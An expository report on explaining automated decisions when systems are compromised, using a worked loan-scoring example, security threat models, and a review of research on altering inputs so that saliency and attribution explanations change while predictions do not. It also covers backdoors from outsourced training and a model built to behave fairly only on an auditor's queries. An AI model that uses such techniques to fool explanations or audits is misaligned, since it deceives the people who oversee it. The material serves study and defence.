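# Explaining AI decisions when the system has been attacked, and what explanations give away

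## Explanations of automated decisions and the three things security protects

An automated decision is one that a computer program makes about a person or a case with little or no human judgement. For example, a lender's software may refuse a loan, a hospital system may flag a scan, or a payment network may block a card. The program is often a model, which developers have trained on past examples to turn an input into an output such as a score, a class or a text. People affected by the output often want to know the reasons for it, as do the doctors, bank staff and auditors who have to act on it and the developers who look for faults in it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that develops methods for explaining these outputs. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of work on the security of explanation methods up to March 2024, cites the European Union's data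 protection law and its AI Act as reasons such methods are used more widely.

Some models need no separate explanation method, because a reader can follow a short points formula or a small decision tree directly. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, since its output depends on millions or billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. For these models, developers use post-hoc explanations, in which a separate procedure analyses the finished model and computes an account of the output. Pachl and colleagues note that because this procedure is different from the one that produced the decision, an attacker can make the two disagree.

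### The chain of evidence

Nobody observes the reason for a model's decision directly. People infer it from evidence, and the evidence forms a chain:

- the input x, the facts about the case that went into the model;
- the model f, which turns x into an output f(x);
- the training data D, the past cases from which the developers obtained f;
- the explanation method h, which takes the model and the input and returns an account of the output, h(f, x);
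- the records of what happened: which input arrived, which version of f ran, what came out and when, and which settings of h produced the explanation.

Different questions depend on different links. An applicant who asks why they were refused needs x, f and h. Someone who asks why the formula weighs debt so heavily also needs D, and anyone who doubts that this formula ran on this file needs the records. Pachl and colleagues map the points where an attacker can strike, covering the input, the model, the training data and the explanation method. Their map omits the records, which matter as soon as time passes. If a lender retrains its model every month, the model running in June differs from the one that refused somebody in March, and only the records show which one needs explaining.

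An adequate explanation answers the question asked, is faithful to the process that ran, and rests on evidence its recipient has reason to trust. Undermining just one of these conditions can make an adequate explanation impossible.

### One loan and four explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

score = 2·income − 3·debt + 1·years at address

and approves anyone who scores at least 0. Income and debt are in the lender's own units. The average applicant has income 4, debt 2 and three years at the same address, which gives 8 − 6 + 3 = 5. One particular applicant has income 3, debt 4 and three years at the address. The score is 6 − 12 + 3 = −3, and the lender refuses the loan.

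A formula this short needs no post-hoc explanation. It is useful because anyone can check by hand what the standard methods return.

| | Income | Debt | Years at address | Total or score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| This applicant | 3 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | 1 | |
| LIME weights | 2 | −3 | 1 | |
| Shapley values | −2 | −6 | 0 | −8 |
| Counterfactual | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

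The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input feature changes slightly. Here, one more unit of debt lowers the score by three points, and one more year at the address raises it by one. Because the formula is linear, the gradient is the same for every applicant, so it describes the lender's rule and nothing specific to this person. In a neural network, the gradient varies from input to input, and methods that use it need access to the model's internals.

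LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's outputs. The software makes altered copies of the input, collects the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple model to the results, usually giving the closest copies the most weight. Raising this applicant's income to 4 moves the score from −3 to −1. Lowering the debt to 3 moves it to 0, and adding a year at the address moves it to −2. A linear fit through those points has the weights 2, −3 and 1, which match the gradient because the scoring formula is linear. With a curved model, the fitted weights depend on how far the copies lie from the original and on which copies the software happens to draw, so two runs can give somewhat different explanations even if nobody has tampered with them.

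A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the family of methods that computes or estimates it. The calculation starts from the average applicant, who has a score of 5, and swaps in this applicant's values one at a time. Swapping in the income lowers the score to 3, a contribution of −2. Swapping in the debt then lowers it to −3, a contribution of −6. The applicant's years at the address equal the average, so they contribute nothing. All six orders give the same contributions, again because the formula is linear.

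The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose the lender also took one more point from anyone with income below 4 and debt above 3. If income were counted first, it would subtract 2 points and debt 7. If debt were counted first, it would subtract 6 points and income 3. Averaging the two orders would give Shapley values of −2.5 for income and −6.5 for debt.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, which was −8 in the original example. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of reference. If the reference is an applicant at (3, 3, 3), who just qualifies with a score of 0, the values for the same refusal are (0, −3, 0). Income now has a value of 0, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed.

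A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. With debt at 3 instead of 4, the score is 6 − 9 + 3 = 0, and the lender approves. An income of 4.5 or three more years at the address would also lead to approval. Lowering the debt is the smallest of these changes in raw units, but a method that measured distance differently could return a different one. A counterfactual directly shows the applicant a change that would lead to approval, while the other methods do so only indirectly. However, an applicant who receives only the debt counterfactual cannot see that a low income also counted.

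All four explanations are correct. Years at the address gets a 1 in the gradient and a 0 among the Shapley values because the gradient measures the effect of changing the feature, while the Shapley values measure what set this applicant apart from the average. Checking an explanation therefore requires knowing the method, reference and settings used to produce it.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

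Computer security has long aimed to protect three properties of systems and data: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definitions of these properties from federal law. A compromise is the loss of any of the three.

Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and it covers both personal privacy and proprietary information. An intruder violates it by copying the lender's files and reading the applicant's income and debt, and a competitor violates it by stealing the formula. Neither theft changes the score or the reasons for it, so the lender can still explain the refusal correctly. The explanation itself can also disclose confidential information, since an applicant who receives the gradient (2, −3, 1) learns the lender's weights.

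Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. It includes authenticity (the information really comes from its apparent source) and non-repudiation (a party cannot later deny having sent or approved it). Suppose that, after the refusal, an employee changes the applicant's stored debt from 4 to 2. An auditor who reruns the formula gets 6 − 6 + 3 = 3, an approval. No explanation of the altered file can account for the refusal, so the auditor can at least tell that something is wrong. Had the employee changed the debt to 6, the rerun would give −9, another refusal, and debt would have a Shapley value of −12 instead of −6. If the lender had kept only the verdict and not the original score, the auditor would not notice the change and would unknowingly pass on a false explanation. A faulty disk could also corrupt the record this way. *Cybersecurity Aspects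 of Artificial Intelligence*, an EU-hosted training text for people who work in data protection, accordingly counts accidental as well as malicious alteration.

NIST defines *availability*, the remaining property, as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". An attacker could flood the lender's explanation service with requests during the week in which the applicant must appeal. The file, the formula and the records would all remain secret and unaltered, but the applicant would have no reasons to appeal against. Explanation services may be easier to overload than the scoring itself, because one explanation can take many runs of the model. Without shortcuts, an exact Shapley calculation has to score every combination of features, which means eight combinations for three features and more than a billion for thirty. Practical tools reduce the number by sampling.

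NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in particular. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and four co-authors released the newest edition as a public draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. It concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions on their own towards a goal that someone has set. In announcing the draft, NIST (2026) used "SI", for Super Intelligence, where earlier editions had "AI". Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the latest final edition, define the three losses as goals of an attacker:

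- An availability breakdown is deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system's services.
- An integrity violation is deliberate interference that makes the system misperform against its intended objectives, with predictions that suit the attacker.
- A privacy compromise is the unintended leakage of restricted or proprietary information, including details of the training data or of the model's weights and architecture.

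Vassilev and colleagues write "privacy" where security engineers would usually write "confidentiality", because researchers in the field have come to use the word for both stealing a model's details and exposing the data behind it. For generative AI, which produces text or images, they add misuse as a further goal of attackers, meaning getting round the restrictions an owner has placed on a system.

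Their definition of an integrity violation centres on predictions, so it fits explanations poorly. Pachl and colleagues collect attacks in which someone replaces the input x with a slightly altered x′ so that the prediction stays about the same, f(x′) ≈ f(x), while the explanation changes, h(f, x′) ≠ h(f, x). A lender that tested only the accuracy of its decisions would miss these attacks. The broader legal definition covers them, because an explanation is information and someone has improperly modified it, so it is the better guide for the chain of evidence.

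### Three attackers

How a compromise affects an explanation depends partly on who caused it. Security teams record their assumptions about possible attackers in a threat model, which lists where a system is open to attack, who is likely to attack it, and the likelihood and impact of each threat. The lender's applicants have reason to distinguish between an outsider, a corrupt supplier and the system's operator.

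An outsider, such as a lone hacker, a criminal group or a hostile state, has no authority over the system. Outsiders can often submit inputs and read the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues call query access. They can sometimes also plant material on public websites that developers later use for training data. Vassilev and colleagues also grade attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system's inner workings: little or nothing in a black-box attack, everything in a white-box attack, and something in between in a gray-box attack. Stealing secrets gives an outsider more of this knowledge, so a loss of confidentiality can lead to a loss of integrity.

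Most of the attacks on explanations that Pachl and colleagues reviewed assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the explanation method in use. An outsider who can only query the model is therefore weaker than that literature might suggest. The lender is usually a victim too, so it wants to find out what happened, and its records deserve some trust unless the outsider gained access to them.

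A corrupt supplier provides a part that the lender did not build, such as a data set, a ready-trained model, a software library or the explanation package itself. Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data, model parameters and source code among attackers' capabilities, and they warn that outsourced training creates an opening for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. The supplier deceives both the lender and the applicant. For example, a tampered copy of h might report Shapley values of (−8, 0, 0) for the refused loan. These still add up to −8, so they pass the most obvious arithmetic check, and the lender tells the applicant in good faith that income was the whole problem. Running an independent copy of the method would expose the error.

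The operator is the organisation that runs the system, in this case the lender. It has lawful access to every link in the chain, so it does not need to break in. Standard accounts of security hardly consider such an attacker. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, defines cybersecurity as protection against deliberate interference by external actors, which makes the operator the party being protected. Pachl and colleagues come closer to covering this case by naming AI developers and malicious insiders among those able to attack explanations. But an insider working against an employer has to get past logs and access controls that the employer wants to keep in order, whereas a lender that wants to hide its own reasons is in charge of those safeguards.

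The applicant then depends for evidence on the lender, whose honesty is in doubt. Stronger passwords and better firewalls don't solve this problem. Non-repudiation helps a little. If the lender has to sign and date each explanation, it cannot later deny having given it, and the applicant can compare it with any later explanation.

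## What makes an explanation adequate, and when it cannot be inferred

An applicant who depends on the lender for evidence needs a way to judge the explanation they receive. An adequate explanation must be relevant, faithful and backed by trustworthy evidence, and an explanation can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third.

### Explanations that fail one condition

Suppose the applicant asks why the lender refused this loan, and the lender replies that it trained the model on representative data, tests it for bias every quarter and has put a named manager in charge. All of that may be true and well documented, but none of it explains the refusal. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes process-based explanations like this one, which show that an organisation followed good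 practice in designing and running its system, from outcome-based explanations, which set out the reasoning behind a particular result. The ICO wants organisations to consider both, but this applicant is asking for an outcome-based explanation.

If a tampered explanation package returns Shapley values of (−8, 0, 0), the explanation addresses the question but is unfaithful, because the formula took six of those eight points off for debt. An honest lender can also give an unfaithful explanation by explaining June's model when March's model made the decision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that faithfulness is still well defined for neural networks, because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and compare with a proposed one.

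Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) switched off 12 selected neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. Yavuz then gave the selected neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals. The answers hardly changed, so there was no sign that these neurons carried anything specific to the question. The first test alone would have looked like good evidence that they held the relevant knowledge.

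Finally, suppose the lender sends the correct values (−2, −6, 0) without supporting evidence. The applicant cannot tell them from invented numbers. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a technical specification from a European standards body, is relevant to this condition. It treats "explainability" and "explicability" as interchangeable but defines them differently. Explainability, in a definition ETSI takes from an international standard, is a system's ability to convey the main factors behind its results in terms people understand. Explicability is the "property of an action to be able to be accounted for or understood", which ETSI also describes as "show your working".

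A list of feature attributions could satisfy the definition of explainability, but accounting for a particular action requires records. ETSI therefore wants a running system to collect and validate "irrefutable evidence" about the data and purpose behind its actions. Log entries should give the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved, including where the data came from. However, ETSI does not require a detailed record of every decision, since that could overload a fast system. A lender could follow the specification and still have no record of one applicant's refusal.

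### A test for when an explanation can be inferred

The following test is new to this report. People can infer an explanation when every account that fits the evidence, allowing for what an attacker could have changed, leads to the same answer to the question asked. An account is a complete story of the decision: which input arrived, which model ran, what came out, and what anyone altered before or after.

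Let E be the evidence, T the set of changes an attacker could have made, and C(E, T) the set of accounts that could have produced E. The answer to a question q can be inferred if it is the same for every account in C(E, T). Enlarging T can add accounts but never remove any. Because a compromise enlarges the set of changes an attacker could have made, it can make an answer impossible to infer even if the intruder changed nothing.

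In the earlier example, an employee changed the stored debt from 4 to 6 after the refusal. An auditor who knows the formula, the verdict and the other two features asks which feature counted most against this applicant, compared with the average applicant, and how far the debt would have had to fall for approval.

| What the auditor assumes | Possible original debt | Counted most against | Fall needed |
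|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could change the file | 6 | Debt | 3 |
| Someone could change debt | Anything above 3 | Debt | Unknown |
| Same, but a protected log holds the score, −3 | 4 | Debt | 1 |
| Someone could change debt and income | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

With income at 3 and three years at the address, the lender refuses only if debt is above 3. Any such debt takes more than three points off the score, compared with two for income, so the auditor can say that debt counted most without knowing the amount. The protected score also determines how far debt had to fall. If the intruder could have changed income as well, the auditor could not even say which factor counted most, since an original file with income 1 and debt 2 would also have led to a refusal, entirely because of income. An auditor who wrongly assumes that nobody could alter the file gets a definite but false answer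 of 3.

The test depends heavily on the threat model. If an attacker could have changed anything, no explanation would pass, so somebody has to justify the limits on T. The test is also stricter than everyday inquiry, in which people often accept the most probable explanation. That is reasonable for disk faults, which occur at measurable rates, but an attacker chooses the changes that mislead most, so past frequencies are a poor guide.

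The closest published work is *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which treats explanations as quantities that researchers infer from traces of a computation. Its title refers to a study in which a dead salmon in a brain scanner seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis did not correct for the number of statistical tests. The paper examines whether the traces determine a single explanation, a property that statisticians call identifiability. It attributes false or fragile explanations to noisy estimates, explanations too simple for the system, measurements that don't capture what the explanation claims, and incompatible explanations that fit equally well. All of these can occur without an attacker, and the test above adds tampering as another source of rival explanations.

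### Four failures

An applicant can end up without an adequate explanation in four ways:

- **A false explanation** does not match how the model produced the output, like the one from the auditor who trusts the altered file.
- **An unverifiable explanation** may be true, but its recipient has no means of telling it from a false one.
- **No explanation** is available, because the records are gone or the service cannot be reached in time.
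- **An explanation that misses the cause** is true of the model but leaves out why the model received the input it did.

The last of these can pass every check on the model. Suppose the applicant's real debt is 2, and an intruder changes the recorded figure to 4 the day before the decision. The model scores the file at −3 and the lender refuses the loan. The Shapley values (−2, −6, 0) are faithful, the logs match them, and a rerun gives −3 again. The debt figure did cause the refusal. But the change given in the counterfactual explanation is to reduce the debt from 4 to 3, when the applicant's debt is already 2. With the true figure, the score would have been 3 and the lender would have approved the loan.

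The explanation adequately answers why the model refused this file, but not why the applicant didn't get the loan. Recomputing the explanation cannot reveal that gap, so somebody has to compare the file with a source outside the lender's system, such as the applicant's bank statements.

### Ambiguity without an attacker

Software that nobody has tampered with can also give conflicting explanations. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model, person and prediction. SHAP fills in missing features from a random sample of other people's data, so its results can change between runs. In their example, one run attributes a refused loan to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the next attributes it to savings, the checking account and credit history. On one large credit data set, with one type of neural network,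 two runs ranked different features first in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller data sets, the same feature ranked first in about 96–97% of runs.

The attributions themselves changed little, but when several features have similar attributions, a small change reorders them, and people usually read the ranking. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs. Their findings mean an investigator cannot treat two different explanations of the same decision as proof of tampering. An attacker could also hide small changes within the normal variation between runs.

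Training is another source of ambiguity, because the same data can often produce many models of nearly equal accuracy, called a Rashomon set. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where models reach the same decision about the same person on different grounds. The paper looks for these cases by comparing feature attributions, but notes that different attributions do not prove that the models work differently.

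That caution is justified because attributions can differ even for a single model. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) applied four explanation methods to one neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes, and all four accounts differed. SHAP counted the patient's body mass index against the prediction, while LIME counted it in favour. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation should depend on the model actually used. If the lender knows which model ran, its decision is not ambiguous just because equally accurate models exist. Those models become compatible accounts when the version record is missing or when someone could have swapped the model.

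Even an exact attribution for a known model can fail to answer the applicant's question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved this for methods that are complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output. When the model has no interactions between features, a linear method gives each feature the attribution it would have on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input.

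The loan example shows why this is a problem. Suppose the reference is someone who matches the refused applicant except for having a debt of 2, and so scores 3. The applicant, with a debt of 4, scores −3, so completeness requires the attribution for debt to be −6. The lender's formula fits that number, but so does a different model that gives scores of 3, −5 and −3 to debts of 2, 3 and 4. Under the second model, cutting the debt from 4 to 3 would lower the score, so an applicant who saw only "debt: −6" could not know whether paying off some debt would help.

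Bilodeau and colleagues show that this holds generally, because a sufficiently flexible class of models contains, for any attribution value and any behaviour near the input, a model with both. They treat the applicant's question as a statistical test between two behaviours, such as a score that rises with debt and one that falls with it. If someone sees only the attribution, their worst-case rates of correct answers under the two behaviours add up to at most 1, the same total that a coin toss achieves.

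This result describes the worst case and does not cover linear models such as the lender's formula. For very small changes to a feature, the gradient gives reliable answers. But the researchers also trained ten ordinary neural networks on each of eight data sets and found the same weakness. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing, both at telling which way to change a feature and whether the model was sensitive to it. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did on images. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead.

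To overcome this limit, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model many times on altered inputs chosen to fit the question. Their theorem limits what people can infer from an attribution, but someone with access to the model can still find the answer, provided it is the model that made the decision. BSI's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, is more sceptical about post-hoc methods in general and calls their secure and reliable use in official assessments questionable.

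Looking inside the model does not always produce a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits (parts of a network) could each reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Yavuz found something similar when testing three small language models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons often made a model prefer the intermediate answer, Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full group changed the preferred answer, overwriting either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to change it.

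In those cases, the question "Which neurons were responsible?" has no single answer, but "either group is enough" is a good one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from underspecification, in which there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. More targeted experiments on the network help with overdetermination, while underspecification calls for tighter limits on which explanations are acceptable.

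### A claimed barrier to certifying fairness

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) make the broader claim that post-hoc methods can never certify that a model reasons fairly. They call explanations fair if people with the same task-relevant features receive the same distribution of explanations, regardless of protected attributes such as race or gender. Their identifiability proposition states that, for any post-hoc method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model to which the method gives identical distributions of explanations.

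As written, the proposition conflicts with the definition. The definition refers only to explanations, so two models with the same explanation for every person are either both fair or both unfair. The conflict disappears if "identical" means identical only when everyone is pooled, but then an auditor could tell the models apart by comparing the groups.

The proof sketch supports a different and more useful claim. It constructs a model that imitates a fair one on the auditor's queries but treats real applicants unfairly. An auditor who sees only the answers to those queries cannot tell this model from the fair one. This is a danger for LIME and SHAP, which query artificial inputs that a model may be able to recognise. But the deception works only if the audit queries differ from ordinary applications. An auditor who compares decisions on past applications, drawn at random from a record the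 lender cannot edit, observes the unfair behaviour directly.

Popoola and Sheppard describe the barrier as permanent and as a consequence of limited access to the model. Their proof, however, relies on someone who builds a model to deceive the auditor, so it describes a compromise of the evidence. In the terms of the inference test, the ability to recognise audit queries adds compatible accounts, and a trustworthy sample of real decisions removes them. (A separate proof covers people who see only the explanations a remote service sends them.)

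They also offer a causal argument. Each person belongs to only one group, so nobody observes the explanation that person would have received in another. An auditor with access to the model can partly get round this by changing the recorded group and running the model again. But features such as postcode or occupation might also have been different, and these are harder to account for.

### Is "the system was tampered with" an explanation?

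A statement that the system was attacked can be an adequate explanation if it is specific enough. "An intruder changed your debt from 2 to 4, and with the correct figure you would have scored 3" answers the applicant's question and is fully adequate if evidence supports it. Saying only that someone tampered with the system does not establish that the tampering made a difference. If the applicant's debt really was 4 and the intruder had only changed the years at the address from 3 to 2, the score would have dropped from −3 to −4, and the lender would have refused either way.

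Detecting tampering is also easier than reversing it. ETSI recommends cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from data, which can show that someone altered the data between sender and receiver. A hash alone will not normally reveal the original value, so the lender may be able to prove that someone changed the file but not explain the refusal. A lender with something to hide could also blame an intruder, so a claim of tampering needs evidence like any other explanation.

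### Do people need the true cause?

Many applicants mainly want to get a wrong decision overturned, and for that they may not need to know what caused it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine what would be enough to contest a decision. Standard explanations are weak grounds. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, and the applicant suspects the model because this seems backwards. Even if that intuition is right, it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near this case, and its decision about this applicant could still be correct.

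Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards. The first is disagreement among equally well-supported models. The researchers estimate that if 30 out of 100 such models would approve the applicant, a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of getting the case wrong. The second is relevant information that the model did not use, such as the dated drafts of a student whom software flags for cheating. The third is a wrong feature value. The researchers prove that a decision is open to challenge if the model is otherwise correct and the applicant can show that the true values would have led to a different decision.

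That result fits the altered debt figure. The applicant needs a bank statement showing a debt of 2 and the chance to run the model with that value, which returns an approval. The appeal doesn't depend on who changed the figure or how. The ICO also lists incorrect input data as a reason to challenge a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

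The objection therefore largely succeeds for the applicant's purposes. It does not help the lender's security team, which has to find the intruder, or other applicants whose files the intruder may have altered. A compromise can also weaken the grounds for an appeal. If someone poisoned the training data, every model trained on it may make the same mistake, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the decision was sound. Running the model with corrected values is useful only if the lender provides the model it actually used. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to make correct decisions. They leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the lender's interests conflict with the applicant's.

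## Altered inputs that change the explanation

An attacker can alter an input so slightly that nobody notices, leaving the decision unchanged but overturning its explanation. Such changes are much harder to catch than a debt figure changed from 2 to 4, which an applicant can spot by checking a bank statement. Researchers have studied these attacks mainly with images, where small changes to thousands of pixels can remain invisible.

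### Why a tiny change is enough

A small ripple in a model's output barely affects its predictions, but it can make the gradient, the output's slope at one input, swing widely. For example, a model with one feature x might output f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x). From a distance, its graph looks like a straight line with a slope of 1. The ripple never moves the output by more than 0.01, but the slope is 1 + 10·cos(1000x), which varies between −9 and 11.

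| x | Output | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| π/2000 ≈ 0.0016 | 0.0116 | 1 | −10,000 |
| π/1000 ≈ 0.0031 | 0.0031 | −9 | 0 |

Moving x from 0 to π/1000 changes the output by about 0.003, but the slope goes from 11 to −9. Anyone who used the gradient as an explanation would conclude that raising x raises the output steeply at the first point and lowers it steeply at the second.

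Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. For a model with many features, the Hessian is a table of numbers that records how the slope for each feature changes as any feature changes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) approximates the change in the gradient caused by a small alteration δ as the Hessian times δ. The approximation holds only for steps so short that the curvature hardly varies. In the example, the curvature at x = 0 is zero, so the approximation would wrongly predict no change for the whole step. Multiplying the average curvature, about −6,366, by the step length, 0.00314, gives the correct change of −20.

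Unlike the lender's linear formula, neural networks have curvature that an attacker can exploit, and images also let the attacker alter many features at once. Ghorbani and colleagues show why the number of features matters with a simple model that passes a weighted sum of the pixel values through a curve. Suppose there are d pixel values with equally large weights, whose squares add up to 1. Raising each value by ε where its weight is positive, and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative, moves the sum by ε√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the sum moves by about 388ε even though each value changes by only ε.

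In that model, the same alteration also changes the prediction, and it scales every pixel's gradient by the same factor, so the pixels keep their ranking. Deeper networks lack this safeguard. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the alterations that most affect the explanation can point in a quite different direction from those that most affect the prediction, so an attacker can change one without the other.

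### The first experiments

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) credits Ghorbani and colleagues with the first attack on explanation methods. They took 512 photographs that a standard network classified correctly and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then compared the explanations from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT before and after the change. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity with its activity on a reference input.

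Even random noise of this size left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. A person would notice less change than this figure suggests, because the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. Deliberate alterations were far more effective and could move the highlighted area. In one photograph, it moved to a cloud above a truck that the network still recognised. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack. Smaller images were also harder to attack, as expected from the argument about the number of pixels.

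Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. They used a network that distinguished roses from sunflowers. Across 200 test images, on average only two of the five most influential training images were still in the top five after the attack. For one sunflower image, the most influential training images had been sunflowers and yellow petals. After an invisible alteration, the network was even more confident that the image showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images were pink and red roses.

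These attacks mostly pushed the explanation away from the original. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can choose the new explanation. In one demonstration, they altered a photograph of a dog until its explanation matched that of a cat photograph. In another, they made the explanation map display the words "this explanation was manipulated". Their software adjusted the image to bring its explanation closer to the target while penalizing any change in the network's output.

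The tests covered six explanation methods, with 100 images each. Every image kept its original classification, and the typical change in the network's output was around 0.001. Three other network designs gave comparable results. The attack therefore doesn't depend on a flaw in one method or one network, although it requires full knowledge of the network.

### How curvature limits the attack

Dombrowski and colleagues also worked out how much a gradient can change while the output stays the same. Inputs with equal output form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map. The gradient points at right angles to the contour, so it turns quickly wherever the contour bends sharply. On a circular contour with a radius of 0.001, for example, moving 0.00314 along the contour leads to the opposite side, where the gradient points in the opposite direction.

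Their theorem covers networks built with softplus, a smooth function that approximates the more common ReLU. ReLU returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, which puts a kink at zero. A setting called β controls how closely softplus follows that kink. For two nearby inputs p and p₀ on the same contour, the theorem states:

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

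Here h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, λ is the greatest curvature of the contour in that area, d is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the contour, and C depends on the network's weights. Two images that look almost identical can be far apart along a winding contour, so the bound may allow a large change in h between them. Lowering β tightens the bound. An ordinary ReLU network corresponds to an infinite β, for which the bound sets no limit. The theorem covers only gradients, but Dombrowski and colleagues expect something similar to hold for methods that pass relevance scores backwards through the network, because their experiments gave similar results for both.

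### Three kinds of attack

An attacker may want to change the explanation, the prediction or both. The survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) classifies attacks on this basis. The examples below use a hypothetical hospital system that looks for tumours and highlights the part of the scan that led to its prediction.

| Attack | Prediction | Explanation | Example |
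|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Same | Altered | The system flags the tumour but highlights healthy tissue |
| Explanation-preserving | Altered | Same | The system misses the tumour, and the highlighting looks as it did before |
| Dual | Altered | Altered | The system misses the tumour and highlights something that makes this look reasonable |

A prediction-preserving attack does harm when someone acts on the explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the explanation to choose where to take a biopsy. Explanation-preserving and dual attacks instead hide a wrong decision behind an explanation that looks normal. They are a particular problem for security tools that detect tampered inputs by looking for suspicious explanations.

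People are not a reliable safeguard either. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study in which 140 participants gave 3,500 judgements on whether a model had correctly classified a film review as positive or negative. Manipulated explanations deceived many of them.

It is less clear how easily an outsider could carry out such attacks. For his dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) trained three networks of the same design on the same images. Inputs altered to forge one network's explanations did not forge those of the other two. Keeping a model secret therefore gives some protection. However, Baniecki and Biecek list attacks that find suitable alterations by querying the model, without seeing inside it. They note that the evidence on image models is narrow, since 8 of the 11 studies they reviewed used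 the same collection of photographs, ImageNet.

### Defining a robust explanation

To test a defence, researchers need to define how stable an explanation should be. A useful definition is that for nearby inputs with the same class, explanations differ by at most ε. More precisely, an explanation method h is robust around an input x if, for every input x′:

if d(x, x′) ≤ δ and F(x′) = F(x), then d(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ ε

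F(x) is the predicted class, such as "approve" or "refuse", and d measures distance between inputs or between explanations. The limit δ should be at least as large as any change that could go unnoticed. The condition on the class is there because "Why was this refused?" and "Why was this approved?" may reasonably have different answers.

Noppel and Wressnegger compare this definition with stricter ones and reject several as useless. If all explanations had to be similar, people would learn almost nothing from them about their own cases. Requiring identical explanations within each class is no better. The lender refuses an applicant with income 3 and debt 4 mainly because of debt, and refuses one with income 1 and debt 2 entirely because of income. Giving both the same explanation would mislead at least one of them.

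If features can vary continuously, requiring identical explanations only for nearby inputs would still give everyone the same explanation. A chain of small steps would connect any applicant to any other, and each step would have to leave the explanation unchanged.

Defences against different attackers can also conflict. Suppose a hospital requires explanations to stay similar for all nearby inputs, regardless of class. This protects against an attacker who wants to change the explanation, but helps one who wants to change the verdict while keeping the explanation the same. The hospital could instead require the explanation to change substantially whenever the verdict changes. That would expose the explanation-preserving attack, but help an attacker who wants to change both and doesn't care what the new explanation is. Noppel and Wressnegger conclude that a defender has to choose which attacks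 to expect.

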